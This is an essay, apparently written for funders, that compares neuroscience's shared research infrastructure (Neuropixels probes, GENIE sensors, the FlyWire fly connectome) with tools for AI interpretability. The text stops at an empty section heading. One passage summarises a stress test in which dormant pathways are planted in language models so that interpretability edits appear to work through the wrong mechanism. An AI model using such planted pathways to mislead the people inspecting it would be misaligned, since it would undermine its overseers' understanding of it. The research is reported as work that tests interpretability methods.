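# What neuroscience's large shared-tool projects suggest about funding interpretability infrastructure

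## What do brain research and AI interpretability have in common, and where do they differ?

Neuroscience studies nervous systems, from the few hundred neurons of a roundworm to the human brain. Interpretability is a much younger field, a branch of AI research that explains a model's behaviour from the computations inside it. Researchers in both fields study networks with a very large number of simple units. They can see the inputs and outputs, and want to know what happens in between.

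Since the early 2000s, neuroscientists have put much money and effort into shared infrastructure, meaning tools, data, standards and computing that many groups use and no single group needs to rebuild. Some of these projects changed how the whole field works, and at least one was an expensive disappointment. Interpretability researchers now depend on shared tools too, and very small teams maintain many of them. A funder who wants faster progress on understanding AI models might reasonably ask what neuroscience got for its money. How far the answer applies to interpretability depends on how similar the two fields are. Their methods are very similar, but their shortages, which matter more to a funder, are mostly different.

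### What each field records

Neurons signal mostly through spikes, electrical pulses that last about a thousandth of a second. Neuroscientists record spikes by placing a fine electrode next to the cell. They can also use a microscope to film neurons that carry a protein which glows when the cell is active. A brain scanner can follow blood flow through a person's head, but each point in a scan blends the activity of a great many cells. To map the wiring, anatomists cut tissue into very thin slices, photograph the slices in an electron microscope and trace every cell from one slice to the next. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons in a piece of nervous system and the connections between them.

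A language model is easier to describe than a brain. It is a program that splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, passes the lists through a stack of layers, and scores every token that could come next. Training sets the weights, which are the numbers that the layers multiply by, and they stay fixed afterwards. The activations are the numbers that the program computes along the way, and they differ for every input. Interpretability researchers work with both, which together make up the model internals.

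An artificial neural network's weights correspond roughly to the brain's wiring, and its activations to the brain's spikes. But He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* that a living neuron has its own chemistry and distinct working parts. An artificial neuron, by contrast, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and applies a simple function to the total.

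### A prompt, a layer and a change

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of an interpretability experiment. NNsight is a software library for reading and changing model internals, and NDIF is a shared computing service that runs the experiments. The example gives the prompt "The truth is the" to Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with about 8 billion weights. At layer 16, about halfway through the model, the researcher can read the activations. The code sets three of them, neurons 394, 5490 and 8929, to 10 at the last word of the prompt, then lets the remaining layers run. The model produces "lie" where it would have produced "truth".

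The code intervened at a hook point, a named place in a model where software can read or change activations. Each model family arranges its layers a little differently, so somebody has to decide which places correspond across models. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) describes software with 34 hook points that keep the same names across models from GPT-2 (2019) to Gemma 4 (2026). The experiment also needs the model's weights. Llama is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights and run it. Customers of a closed model can only send text and get text back, so they can't access its hook points.

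Three neurons did the job here. More often a single neuron is a poor handle, because it responds to several unrelated things. Interpretability researchers call such neurons polysemantic; neuroscientists, as He and colleagues note, had long studied much the same thing under the name of mixed selectivity. So researchers look for features instead. A feature is a direction or pattern in a model's activations that appears to stand for one concept. The best-known tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. In symbols, the SAE approximates an activation *x* as

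*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ

where the *d*'s are the directions in the dictionary, *b* is a constant offset and each *f* is the strength of one feature. Training pushes down the error of the approximation and also holds nearly all of the *f*'s at zero, so that each activation comes out as a short list. Somebody then reads the texts on which, say, feature 812 is active and gives it a name. Researchers can also turn a feature up or down while the model runs, which they call steering. In 2024 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, briefly offered a Claude with its Golden Gate Bridge feature turned far up, and whatever the user asked, the answer came round to the bridge.

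### The advantages of artificial networks, in 2021 and now

In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, Chris Olah (2021), a co-founder of Anthropic, listed six reasons his job seemed much easier than a neuroscientist's. Interpretability researchers can record every neuron in a network on as many inputs as they like, without noise, and return later to exactly the same neurons. They know both the connections and their strengths, whereas a brain's connectome omits the strengths. Image networks reuse the same weights across the whole picture, so there are far fewer distinct neurons to study. The early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, have about 1,000, compared with some 150 million in the first visual area of the human brain. Researchers can construct an input that activates a neuron as strongly as possible to see what it detects, and they can delete or edit any part of the network. They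 can all study the same network, so colleagues know its neurons by number. The work also causes no animal suffering and needs no ethics board approval.

Olah was writing mostly about image networks. The largest open-weight models of 2026 are language models with more than a hundred thousand times as many weights as InceptionV1, and some items on the list apply to them better than others.

Recording every unit is still possible, but it has become a serious engineering job. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes recording activations to train an SAE on Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with about a trillion weights from the Chinese company Moonshot. Goodfire's engineers recorded a single layer while the model read 3 billion tokens, a little under half of English Wikipedia, and the recording filled 33 terabytes after compression.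 The model has dozens of layers, so a recording of all of them would exceed a thousand terabytes. A naive setup running at 100 tokens a second would have taken about a year to record the single layer. By modifying the software that serves the model, the team got 14,000 tokens a second out of one machine with eight GPUs (the processors that run AI models), which would let ten such machines finish in about six hours. Much of the effort went into working out which activation belonged to which word, because fast serving software splits up long prompts and mixes text from different requests.

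Researchers can also inspect a model's weights if the developer publishes them. Moonshot did so in July 2026 for a larger model, Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights; the software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 terabytes. Reading algorithms directly from the weights, which Olah held a patient reader could do, remains mostly a hope for large language models. Current methods typically explain a narrow set of capabilities, prompts or neurons, according to the review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). Reusing weights no longer keeps the number of neurons small either; Llama-3.1-8B, a small model by present standards, has about 459,000 neurons of the sort in the experiment above. Constructed inputs are also somewhat less trusted now. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite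 later tests in which the resulting pictures could look compelling but be only weakly related to the model's computation.

An AI model can give different answers to the same request even with all deliberate randomness switched off. The AI company Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to an open-weight model with 235 billion weights. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports 80 different answers. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". The differences came from rounding. A server groups requests that arrive together, and the size of the group changes the order in which the GPU adds numbers. A different order gives a slightly different sum, which occasionally changes the next word. When the engineers forced a fixed order, all 1,000 answers were identical.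 In a separate speed test on a smaller model, their best version took 42 seconds for a job that normally takes 26. Interpretability researchers can therefore still repeat a model's computation exactly if they accept slower runs, whereas neuroscientists have no way to do the same with a brain.

Editing activations is as easy as Olah said, but it has become less clear what a successful edit proves. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, showed that common editing methods often push activations outside the range they take in normal use. The model may then reach the expected answer by a route it otherwise never takes, leading the researcher to the wrong conclusion about how the model normally works.

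Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how easily this happens. They planted extra pathways in four language models of 124 million to 7 billion weights, and then ran 1.4 million edits. The pathways stay inactive on every test prompt, so the models behave as before. One popular method, distributed alignment search, looks for the direction in the activations that best flips the model's answer. On a task about the pronouns "he" and "she", with the more visible kinds of planted pathway in place, 81 to 100 per cent of its successful edits drew most of their effect from the planted pathways. This is a stress test, so it doesn't give an error rate for real models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, almost no successful edit showed the warning sign they looked for. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 per cent did on one grammar task, under a version of the search that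 they had deliberately steered away from the genuine signal. It is still unknown whether the problem grows or shrinks in models a hundred times larger.

In both brains and language models, removing one part can change how other parts behave. Hu and colleagues note that when neuroscientists suddenly silence a song area in a zebra finch, its singing breaks down at once, but a bird that permanently loses the same area recovers its song. The sudden silencing must have disrupted other areas downstream. When a researcher removes one component of a language model, later components partly compensate for the loss, by an amount that varies from input to input.

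### Borrowing in both directions

Some borrowing between the two fields happened long ago. *Understanding Large Language Models* notes that a linear probe, a simple classifier that tests whether a concept can be read from a model's activations, is essentially the same method that brain-imaging researchers call multi-voxel pattern analysis.

He and colleagues, a group from both fields, think interpretability researchers should also adopt some of the caution neuroscientists have learned from experience. Information about almost anything turns up almost everywhere in a mouse's brain, so decoding it from some neurons does not show that the brain uses it there. They also point out that better recording tools did not by themselves bring a better understanding of the brain, which is probably the most uncomfortable lesson in the comparison for anyone who plans to spend money on tools. Even the full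 wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* was not enough to explain how the worm behaves, though Olah could fairly reply that the diagram lacks the strengths of the connections. Demba Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, similarly complains that recordings became larger and finer over the past decade while a theory linking computation to intelligent behaviour stayed out of reach.

Hu and colleagues doubt that interpretability researchers have heeded the warnings. They say that researchers working on image networks repeated what neuroscientists had already done. These researchers found single units that respond to recognisable objects, assumed those units were the mechanism, and later learned that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its importance.

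AI research can also help neuroscience. Neuroscientists have little evidence that their standard analysis tools find what they should, so Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposed testing them on artificial networks. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, hope that each field will keep improving the other's methods.

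Olah made his own appeal in 2026, in a keynote to Cosyne, the largest conference in computational neuroscience, which drew 1,366 people to Lisbon. He spoke by video and asked the organisers not to post the talk, so the fullest account is one neuroscientist's notes in the newsletter post *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026). By that account, he told the audience that there were "two to three years" left to influence how AI turns out, and that neuroscientists could help. He argued that language models have neurons too and are easier to study than brains, so if people cannot work out the models, they probably cannot work out the brain either. The reception was cool, and a hostile question drew applause. The neuroscientist accepted both arguments but thought Olah had misjudged his audience. In the neuroscientist's view, scientists who care about intelligent systems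 in general have mostly left for AI already, and those who remain want to understand animals. If that is right, a funder should not count on many neuroscientists changing fields, however well their methods apply to AI.

### What is scarce, and what keeps changing

For much of its history, neuroscience was short of measuring devices. The questions a laboratory could study depended on how many cells it could record and for how long. Funders could help by paying for a better device, as several did with Neuropixels, a silicon probe that records hundreds of neurons at once. In interpretability, the software researchers use to run a model also lets them record its internal activity completely and exactly at no extra cost, but they lack other resources.

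Engineering is one of them. Lin built interp-engine for Neuronpedia, a public site for exploring model internals, and reports more than 40 times the throughput of a widely used general library on one large model. He also compared its outputs with those of other tools on more than 50 models and found errors in several of the other tools. Such errors carry over into every study that relied on them. This work suits research software engineers, whose job is to build and maintain software for scientists, better than it suits doctoral students who need papers.

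Computing is scarce too. Kimi K3's weights alone would fill at least 20 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Shortages like this shape what people study. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues reviewed 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6 per cent of those published since February 2023 used models that score below 40 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25 per cent. Much better open-weight models were available by then. The survey stops in 2024 and tools have improved since, so the share may well be lower now.

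Interpretability researchers also lack agreed methods. Hu and colleagues stress that the features an SAE finds are not the only possible way to break up a model's activity. Two SAEs trained separately can find different individual features even where those features span the same broader space. Neuroscientists also argue about interpretation, but two laboratories using the same probe can at least agree on when a cell fired.

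Outside researchers cannot look inside the strongest AI models unless the companies that own them agree, and a grant to a university cannot buy that permission. Neuroscience has no real parallel to this problem. Open-weight models are a fair substitute for some purposes. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by about four months on average since January. In October 2026, it reported on its *Open-weight models* page that the gap was 6 to 7 months in hacking and other cyber skills. But even a capable substitute is little help to a researcher who wants to know why a particular closed model misbehaved.

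The last big difference is how fast the object of study changes. A laboratory mouse in 2026 has much the same brain as one in 2006, so a probe or a brain atlas can stay useful for decades. AI models are replaced within months. According to release dates collected by Epoch AI, Kimi K2 Thinking came out in November 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K2.6 in April. K3 followed in July. Goodfire's SAE is for K2 Thinking, the oldest of those four. OpenAI went from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026, with releases numbered 5.1 to 5.4 in between. If a three-year grant funds work on the best model available at the start, that model will be several generations old by the end.

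Olah's point about a common specimen holds for basic science, because old open weights remain available and anyone can still study InceptionV1. It holds less well for people who want to know about the systems now in use. The turnover in models also affects some shared products more than others. A dictionary of features describes one model and has to be made again for the next, while a standard set of hook points can carry over if someone adds each new model as it appears. Upkeep is therefore a larger share of the cost than it is for a brain atlas, and it is the part that project grants tend to cover worst.

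### Four ways to organise shared work

Whether a government, a foundation or a company funds the work, the money has to reach an organisation that builds the tools. Four types of organisation recur in both fields.

A dedicated institute has permanent staff and its own budget, and its main job is to build tools or produce data. The Allen Institute in Seattle is the standard example in neuroscience.

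An open platform, such as Neuronpedia, is a public service or software project that outsiders can use and add to. An institute may run it, or only one or two people.

In a consortium, separate laboratories or funders agree to pursue one project with common methods. For instance, the members of the International Brain Laboratory trained mice on the same task in laboratories around the world and pooled the recordings.

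A focused research organisation (FRO) is a temporary nonprofit team, run like a start-up, that builds one defined tool or dataset in about five years. E11 Bio, for example, is an FRO that works on cheaper ways to map connectomes. An FRO's staff work for it full time, as they would at an institute, but they know from the start that the funding has an end date and that someone else will have to maintain what they build.

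## How did neuroscience get recording tools that every laboratory could use?

Neuropixels, a silicon probe, is probably neuroscience's best example of an instrument that no single laboratory could have built and that laboratories worldwide now use. Four charities paid for the first version, and a Belgian research centre made it. The people involved left a fairly full record of what they spent, who made the decisions and how late they finished.

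### One wire for every sensor

A fine metal electrode usually picks up one neuron at a time. An early improvement was the tetrode, a bundle of several wires twisted together. Each wire picks up the same spike at a slightly different strength, so researchers can tell up to about 20 neurons apart. Silicon probes extended the idea by placing a row of sensors, called sites, along a thin needle, called the shank. But in 2013, the probes in most laboratories had only 16 to 64 sites, according to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American science charity.

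Wiring limited the number of recording sites on a probe, because each site needed its own wire along the shank and out to an amplifier. More wires meant a wider shank, which damages more tissue, and more cables than a mouse can carry. Steinmetz, Koch and colleagues (2018) explain in *Challenges and opportunities for large-scale electrophysiology with Neuropixels probes* that the solution was to put the electronics on the probe itself, so that many signals could share one cable.

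These tools required modern chip manufacturing, which was ordinary in industry but which neuroscientists had no way to buy. University workshops had older equipment, and commercial chip plants had little interest in small orders from neuroscientists, according to the Simons Foundation's *A New Era in Neural Recording* (2021).

### "5 million dollars—to make one thing"

Tim Harris, who led applied physics at HHMI's Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, asked semiconductor engineers whether a much denser probe was possible. They said it was, but it would be expensive. "We needed 5 million dollars—to make one thing," he told HHMI later, and he expected a typical government agency to find that too risky. Inside Philanthropy's *Looking Deep Into the Brain With New Technology Bankrolled by Foundations* explains, from the funders' side, that the project cost far more than most government grants would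 cover but far less than a new research facility.

In 2013 HHMI, the Allen Institute, the Gatsby Charitable Foundation and the Wellcome Trust agreed to share the cost. The four charities contributed $5.5 million in total, with Gatsby and Wellcome paying their part as grants to University College London (UCL). Imec, a nonprofit nanoelectronics centre in Leuven, Belgium, agreed to design and make the probe even though the volumes would be small. This was a consortium in the sense introduced earlier, with one product and one manufacturer.

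When HHMI announced the project, the plan was for 38 months of work and wide availability in late 2016. The scientific paper came out in November 2017, and sales began on 31 October 2018, about two years late. The project also cost more than the $5.5 million. At the launch, HHMI mentioned "several million dollars more" from the Allen Institute, Wellcome and HHMI for testing, refinement and specification. Part of the delay came after the prototype worked. According to the Gatsby Charitable Foundation's *Neuropixels silicon probes*, the partners carried on after the 2017 paper to develop and test a model that a factory could make. Funding that ended with the paper would have run out about a year before the probes went on sale.

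### Who wrote the specification

Jun, Steinmetz and colleagues (2017) list seven design goals for their probe in *Fully Integrated Silicon Probes for High-Density Recording of Neural Activity*. The probe needed many closely spaced sites along its shank, a shank thin enough to do little damage, low noise, resistance to interference when the animal moves, and efficient data transmission. It also had to perform well for eight weeks after implantation, which they judged long enough for most research questions in rodents, and be cheap to manufacture in large numbers.

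The finished shank is 10 millimetres long and 70 by 20 micrometres across, thinner than a human hair, and carries 960 recording sites. A base on the same chip amplifies and digitises the signals, then sends them out through a single thin cable. The base has 384 channels, so the probe can record from 384 sites at once. Experimenters choose the sites in software, so they can switch to another part of the brain without moving the probe.

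According to the paper's list of contributions, more than half of its 35 authors helped determine the specifications. Four of those worked at imec, and the others came from Janelia, the Allen Institute and UCL, where researchers were going to use the device. Six people, four of them from imec, designed and produced the hardware. Harris and an imec manager, Silke Musa, ran the project together.

Imec made four versions of the prototype so that the founding members could compare them. The versions differed in whether they had switchable sites and whether they had an amplifier under every site. The amplifiers gave no clear advantage in animals, and they made the probe more sensitive to light, which is a problem because many neuroscientists use light to control cells. Combining them with switches also reduced the number of channels from 384 to 276. The version that went into production has switches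 but no amplifiers under the sites.

A similar probe called Neuroseeker shows why the details mattered. It can record from all 1,356 of its sites at once, so it would have won a contest for the most channels. But in Steinmetz and colleagues' comparison its noise was 31 microvolts, or 12.4 when using half the channels, against 5.5 for Neuropixels, and even room light could disturb its recordings. Several of the people making the comparison had helped develop Neuropixels, so they were not neutral, but they took the noise figures from published measurements.

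Jun and colleagues used two Neuropixels probes to record 741 neurons at once across five brain structures in one awake mouse. By then, the Allen Institute, eight HHMI laboratories and 20 laboratories connected to Gatsby and Wellcome were using more than 400 prototypes. Matt Jones's laboratory in Bristol, one of the testers, went from recording a few dozen neurons at a time in rats to routinely recording more than 600 with the prototypes.

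### Price and supply

Imec was the only supplier and sold the first probes for €1,200 each. It had 600 ready and planned at least 2,400 more for 2019. HHMI expected a queue, so laboratories that ordered 20 or more entered a lottery. The first 30 drawn would get their probes in 2018, and the rest would wait until 2019. Wellcome and Gatsby were still trying to find out how large the market was, so in a notice from the British Neuroscience Association (2018) they asked laboratories in the UK and Ireland that expected to order probes to get in touch.

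Harris and his partners chose not to license the design to a commercial vendor. This kept the price down but left buyers without the technical support that normally comes with a scientific instrument. Laboratories that had tested the prototypes agreed to train newcomers, and users helped each other in a Slack channel that had about 750 members by 2021. Harris told the Simons Foundation, "I was afraid it might collapse, but we're doing fine."

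Prices have stayed within reach of an ordinary grant. A 2025 order form on the Neuropixels site lists five second-generation probes with four shanks each for €8,250, or €1,650 a probe. The year before, five cost €7,500. The acquisition system costs another €3,600, and the laboratory must supply a suitable computer and some other hardware. In 2013 a typical recording system cost about $125,000. Buyers still depend on one manufacturer, imec, and would have no obvious alternative if it lost interest or raised its prices sharply.

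### Sorting the spikes

A probe records voltages, and a typical site picks up signals from about seven neurons at once. Researchers therefore have to work out which neuron produced each spike, a step called spike sorting.

It is possible because each neuron also shows up on several neighbouring sites, about nine or ten on average in Jun and colleagues' data. A spike from one cell might be strong on site 200, weaker on 201 and barely visible on 204. The next cell along leaves a different pattern. Many sorting programs treat the recording as a sum of such patterns:

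*V*(*site*, *t*) ≈ Σₖ Σₛ *W*ₖ(*site*, *t* − *t*ₖₛ)

Here *V* is the voltage at a given site and time, *W*ₖ is the pattern that neuron *k* leaves across the sites, and *t*ₖₛ is the time of its *s*-th spike. The program has to find both the patterns and the spike times. An SAE breaks up an activation in much the same way.

With four or sixteen sites, people could do much of this by hand. Neuropixels produces about a gigabyte of data a minute, so researchers wrote new programs that run on GPUs. As of 2018, none was fully automatic. One difficulty is drift, the slight movement of the brain against the probe. It shifts a neuron's pattern up or down the sites, so a program can mistake one cell for two.

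Checking whether the program has sorted the spikes correctly is harder. Steinmetz and colleagues discuss three ways to do it. Researchers can simulate a recording in which they know every spike, but the test is only as good as the simulation. They can also take real spikes from one part of a recording, add them back elsewhere at times they choose, and see whether the program finds them. This keeps the spikes realistic, but it depends on having sorted the original ones correctly. The best check is to put a second electrode right beside one of the cells, but this is difficult and produces only small datasets.

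Two laboratories with identical probes will agree on when a cell fired only if they also sort the spikes the same way. Steinmetz and colleagues advise researchers to test whether an effect holds in their best-isolated neurons before believing it. Interpretability researchers have a harder problem, because neuroscientists at least know that there are real cells to find.

### A second layer of tools, with its own grants

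Imec does not include application software with the probes. According to the Neuropixels site, buyers should download one of two free programs, SpikeGLX or Open Ephys. The shared hardware was therefore useful only because other people maintained shared software.

SpikeGLX gives some idea of the work involved. Each early version worked with only one generation of hardware, because imec kept changing the cables, boards and probes. A later version supported both Neuropixels 1.0 and 2.0, and in 2025 a new interface from imec added support for two more types of probe. SpikeGLX's *History / Older versions* lists 40 releases between March 2018 and December 2025. Many are small repairs, such as fixes for missing samples or for names with dots in them.

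The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gave the Allen Institute a five-year award, from April 2019 to March 2024, to support Neuropixels users through Open Ephys. According to the summary on Grantome, a database of grants, the applicants proposed to hire people to answer users' requests, maintain the code, improve the documentation and make installation easier. They also planned to collect add-ons that users had written and make them more reliable. They argued that laboratories kept developing the same things because they lacked open standards. Very little of this work is research in the usual sense, so a scientist would find it hard to justify in an application for an ordinary project grant. The NIH used a different type of award, meant for research resources.

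Common interfaces have since made the sorting programs easier to exchange and compare. The Allen Institute's *Multi-Neuropixels Electrophysiology* describes a processing pipeline built on the open software package SpikeInterface. The pipeline reads data from either acquisition program, and users can switch sorters by changing one line of code. It then applies standard quality measures and classifiers trained on people's judgements. This makes disagreements between sorters much easier to find, though it does not solve the problem of ground truth.

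### Later versions

Neuropixels 2.0, which its developers described in 2021, is about a third of the size of the original and has four shanks. They also rearranged the recording sites so that software could correct for drift. In their tests, they could follow 90 per cent of neurons for two weeks and 80 per cent for two months. Loren Frank, who was developing a different kind of probe, doubted that the software would handle neurons that fall silent for a while and then start again. Janelia's *Latest Neuropixels probes can track neurons over weeks* (2021) reports that HHMI and UCL stayed on as funders and that institutes in Norway, Belgium and Portugal joined them.

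Other versions came from particular groups of users. Primate researchers wanted a probe long enough for a monkey's brain, and HHMI paid for its development. That probe has 4,416 recording sites on a 45-millimetre shank, according to *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates*. Another version, Neuropixels Ultra, has much smaller and denser sites. The University of Washington reported that it detected twice as many cells in the visual cortex of mice as earlier versions did.

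The third main generation, Neuropixels NXT, was the most expensive. The BRAIN Initiative, a US government programme for brain research tools, funded it with a grant that the Simons Foundation put at $13.5 million, well over twice the headline cost of the original. NIH RePORTER's *Neuropixels NXT* lists Harris, now at Johns Hopkins University, as the principal investigator, with $3.07 million for 2020 alone. He wanted about 2,000 channels per probe instead of 384, and in 2021 he expected prototypes in 2024 and sales in 2025.

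The NIH is also paying for Neuropixels Opto, which can stimulate neurons with light while it records them. HigherGov's *Neuropixels Opto* lists the award at $6.28 million so far, for work from 2023 to 2027. The goal is a probe that imec can make in quantity and sell for around $2,500. The version the team published in 2026 has 960 recording sites and 28 light emitters and is not yet on general sale.

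Within a few years the US government was paying for later versions of the device, though Harris had thought it would find the first one too risky. By then the charities had taken on the risk that the idea might not work, and the government could judge a device that hundreds of laboratories already used. Charities that want to pay for interpretability tools could reasonably hope that government funding will follow theirs too, though they should not count on it.

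### How widely laboratories use it

By mid-2021, imec had shipped thousands of Neuropixels probes to more than 450 laboratories. In the Allen Institute's *Neuropixels Opto sheds new light into deepest regions of the brain* (2026), Nick Steinmetz, one of the developers, estimates that "something like 1000 labs" have set up recordings. *Hair-thin probes advance brain research across species*, from EARA, a European association that supports animal research, reports thousands of laboratories and more than two dozen species. Steinmetz's estimate seems safer. The International Brain Laboratory used the probes to record more than 620,000 neurons in 139 mice, in the largest joint project so far.

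Surgeons have begun to use the probes in people too. 凤凰网科技's *比头发丝还细，科学家用一根探针“监听”人类大脑* (2026), a Chinese report of a feature in *Nature*, describes an operation in London. With the patient's consent, the team briefly inserted a probe into her brain and played words such as "parking spot" and "piggy bank" to her while recording her neurons' responses.

Adoption alone does not show that scientists understand the brain any better, but researchers have used the probe to settle some questions. One was about grid cells, which fire when an animal is at any of several regularly spaced places and seem to help it keep track of where it is. Theorists had predicted that a group of these cells would be active only in certain combinations. If a researcher plotted the activity of the whole group, with one axis for each cell, the points should lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. A handful of cells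 is too few to check this, so the theorists had to wait for an instrument that could record more. With Neuropixels, Edvard Moser's laboratory in Norway recorded 149 grid cells from one group and found the torus, which was still there when the animals slept.

### A better protein, by the thousand

Janelia produced another equally widespread tool, GCaMP, in quite a different way. GCaMP is a protein that makes active neurons glow under a microscope. When a neuron fires, calcium rushes into it, and GCaMP brightens as it binds the calcium. Calcium is a slower and less direct signal than voltage, but a microscope can follow many cells at once without putting a probe among them.

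The first version of such a sensor is seldom very good. Glenn Turner, who directs Janelia's GENIE team, says in *Unleashing the GENIE* (2025) that "a lot of sensors kind of die" between working in a biochemist's test and working in a living animal. Making a sensor work in animals can take years of repetitive testing, which doesn't suit a doctoral thesis. Janelia therefore set up GENIE as a permanent team to do this work. The team belongs to a dedicated institute, and no outside consortium has to agree on what it does.

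GENIE starts from a prototype, usually from a Janelia laboratory, and makes hundreds or thousands of variants of the protein. It tests each one in cultured neurons, identifies the mutations that improve speed or brightness, and combines the best of them. Biology laboratories at Janelia then try the most promising versions in animals before GENIE releases them. The team tested nearly 4,000 variants for a recent sensor that detects GABA, a chemical that neurons use to quieten each other, and more than 9,000 for one that detects glutamate, which mostly excites neurons. Some biologists had asked for a glutamate sensor that stays bright for longer so they could film larger areas, and GENIE released a slow version alongside the fast one.

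The gains from one generation to the next are large enough to change what people can measure. According to Janelia's *jGCaMP8 Calcium indicators*, the fast version of jGCaMP8 brightens four times as quickly as its predecessor and fades two and a half times as quickly. Janelia's catalogue for two earlier generations, GCaMP6 and jGCaMP7, reports that more than 4,000 published studies used them. That figure comes from a sales catalogue, but it is plausible for a standard method.

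GENIE shared jGCaMP8 more than two years before the paper came out. In December 2020, Janelia offered the first batches to anyone who filled in a form. It then handed long-term supply to Addgene, a nonprofit that stores and ships genetic material. Researchers at nonprofit institutions can order the genes from Addgene and ready-made mice from the Jackson Laboratory, while companies need a licence.

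### What the two projects had in common

Neuropixels and GENIE both worked towards measurable targets, such as noise in microvolts or the time a protein takes to light up. This let them drop ideas that had sounded good, as the Neuropixels partners did with the extra amplifiers. They also knew their users, who were already doing similar experiments with worse tools and could test early versions in their own animals. In both cases, somebody other than the inventors took on supplying everyone else. Two successes are limited evidence that these features matter, though, since some failed projects may have had them too.

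Some interpretability tools could meet the same conditions. Interp-engine, for instance, had measurable targets and had Neuronpedia as a user from the start. A specification for a dictionary of features would be much harder to write. Researchers have no agreed test of whether such a dictionary is right, so a team screening 9,000 SAEs would first have to choose the criteria.

Interpretability tools are easier to supply than to support, because copying software costs almost nothing and requires no chip manufacturing. Neuropixels users needed people to answer questions, fix bugs and keep up with new hardware, and the NIH funded that work for five years. Interpretability's maintainers will probably need more of this kind of funding, because AI models are changing so quickly.

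## How did mapping the brain's wiring become a shared pipeline?

In October 2024, *Nature* published a map of every neuron in the brain of an adult fruit fly. The map contains 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, the contacts where one neuron passes signals to another. The first such wiring map, or connectome, was of the worm *C. elegans* and covered only 302 neurons. It took more than ten years in the 1970s and 1980s, according to Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains*.

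Unlike Neuropixels, the fly map had no single plan from start to finish. One laboratory took the images, other groups wrote programs to trace the cells and find the synapses, and hundreds of people corrected the results through an online platform called FlyWire. Each group shared its work, so the next could build on it.

### From a brain to a searchable map

A fly's brain is smaller than a poppy seed. Davi Bock's laboratory, then at Janelia, screened the brains of several week-old female flies and picked one. The team cut it into about 7,000 slices, each 40 nanometres thick, and photographed them with an electron microscope. This produced 21 million images, according to AAU's *Mapping an Entire (Fly) Brain*, an account from Princeton University. The images fill about 100 terabytes, according to UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain*.

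*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) describes the next steps. Slices shift and warp, so the images do not line up by themselves. A Princeton group led by Mala Murthy and Sebastian Seung used a neural network to predict how far each patch of a slice has to move to match the neighbouring slice. Another network marked the boundaries between cells, and software joined the pieces that seemed to belong to the same cell. Programs from other groups located the synapses and predicted which chemical each neuron releases. The chemical usually indicates whether a neuron excites or quietens its targets.

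Automatic tracing still often goes wrong. The software may split one neuron into several pieces or merge two neurons that only touch. People then have to find and correct these errors, a step called proofreading.

Labelling follows proofreading. In *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* (2024), Philipp Schlegel and colleagues sorted the fly's neurons into more than 8,400 types. They took many of the types from an earlier partial map so that researchers could match cells between the two maps. The last step is release. FlyWire's website, Codex, lets anyone look up a neuron and its partners without downloading the data or writing code, and about 10,000 people had used it by October 2024.

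Errors at one stage of the pipeline also carry over into later stages. Julia Buhmann and colleagues trained their synapse-finding program on 1,965 examples from three tiny cubes in one region of the brain. The program does worse on some kinds of cell, including sensory neurons, and the finished map has the same weakness. Dorkenwald and colleagues therefore ignore connections with fewer than five synapses in their own analyses, but they publish the unfiltered data so users can choose a different cutoff.

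### Three funders and some luck

Several funders paid for the work. HHMI supported the imaging through Janelia, and Bock's team released the images to the public in 2018. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, paid to develop tracing tools through MICrONS, a five-year programme to map a piece of mouse brain. The NIH's BRAIN Initiative supported the later work through three grants to Murthy and Seung, which FlyWire lists on its site. Princeton added money from its endowment.

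The former manager of MICrONS writes in The Transmitter's *Solving intelligence requires new research and funding models* that the fly map "almost didn't happen" because it took a chance alignment of three unusual funders (Janelia, IARPA and the NIH). The essay argues that science should not have to wait for another such coincidence. It also proposes a new billion-dollar institute, so its author has a reason to stress how fragile the old arrangement was.

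This is partly right, since no funder was responsible for the whole map, and if one had dropped out, the others would not have been obliged to fill the gap. But the project did not depend only on luck. Bock's images were public, so any group with good enough software could have started from them. A single institute had also already managed a large part of the job. In 2020 a team led by Janelia finished the "hemibrain", a map of about 25,000 neurons in the central part of a fly's brain.

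The hemibrain team used a different kind of electron microscope, which gives sharper images in depth but is slower, more expensive and harder to run, because software at the time was still poor at aligning and tracing images like Bock's. A few years later, better software had made the cheaper images good enough. FlyWire's team needed an estimated 33 person-years to proofread a whole brain, while proofreading the hemibrain, which covers only part of one, took 50 person-years with similar accuracy.

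### One graph for everyone to edit

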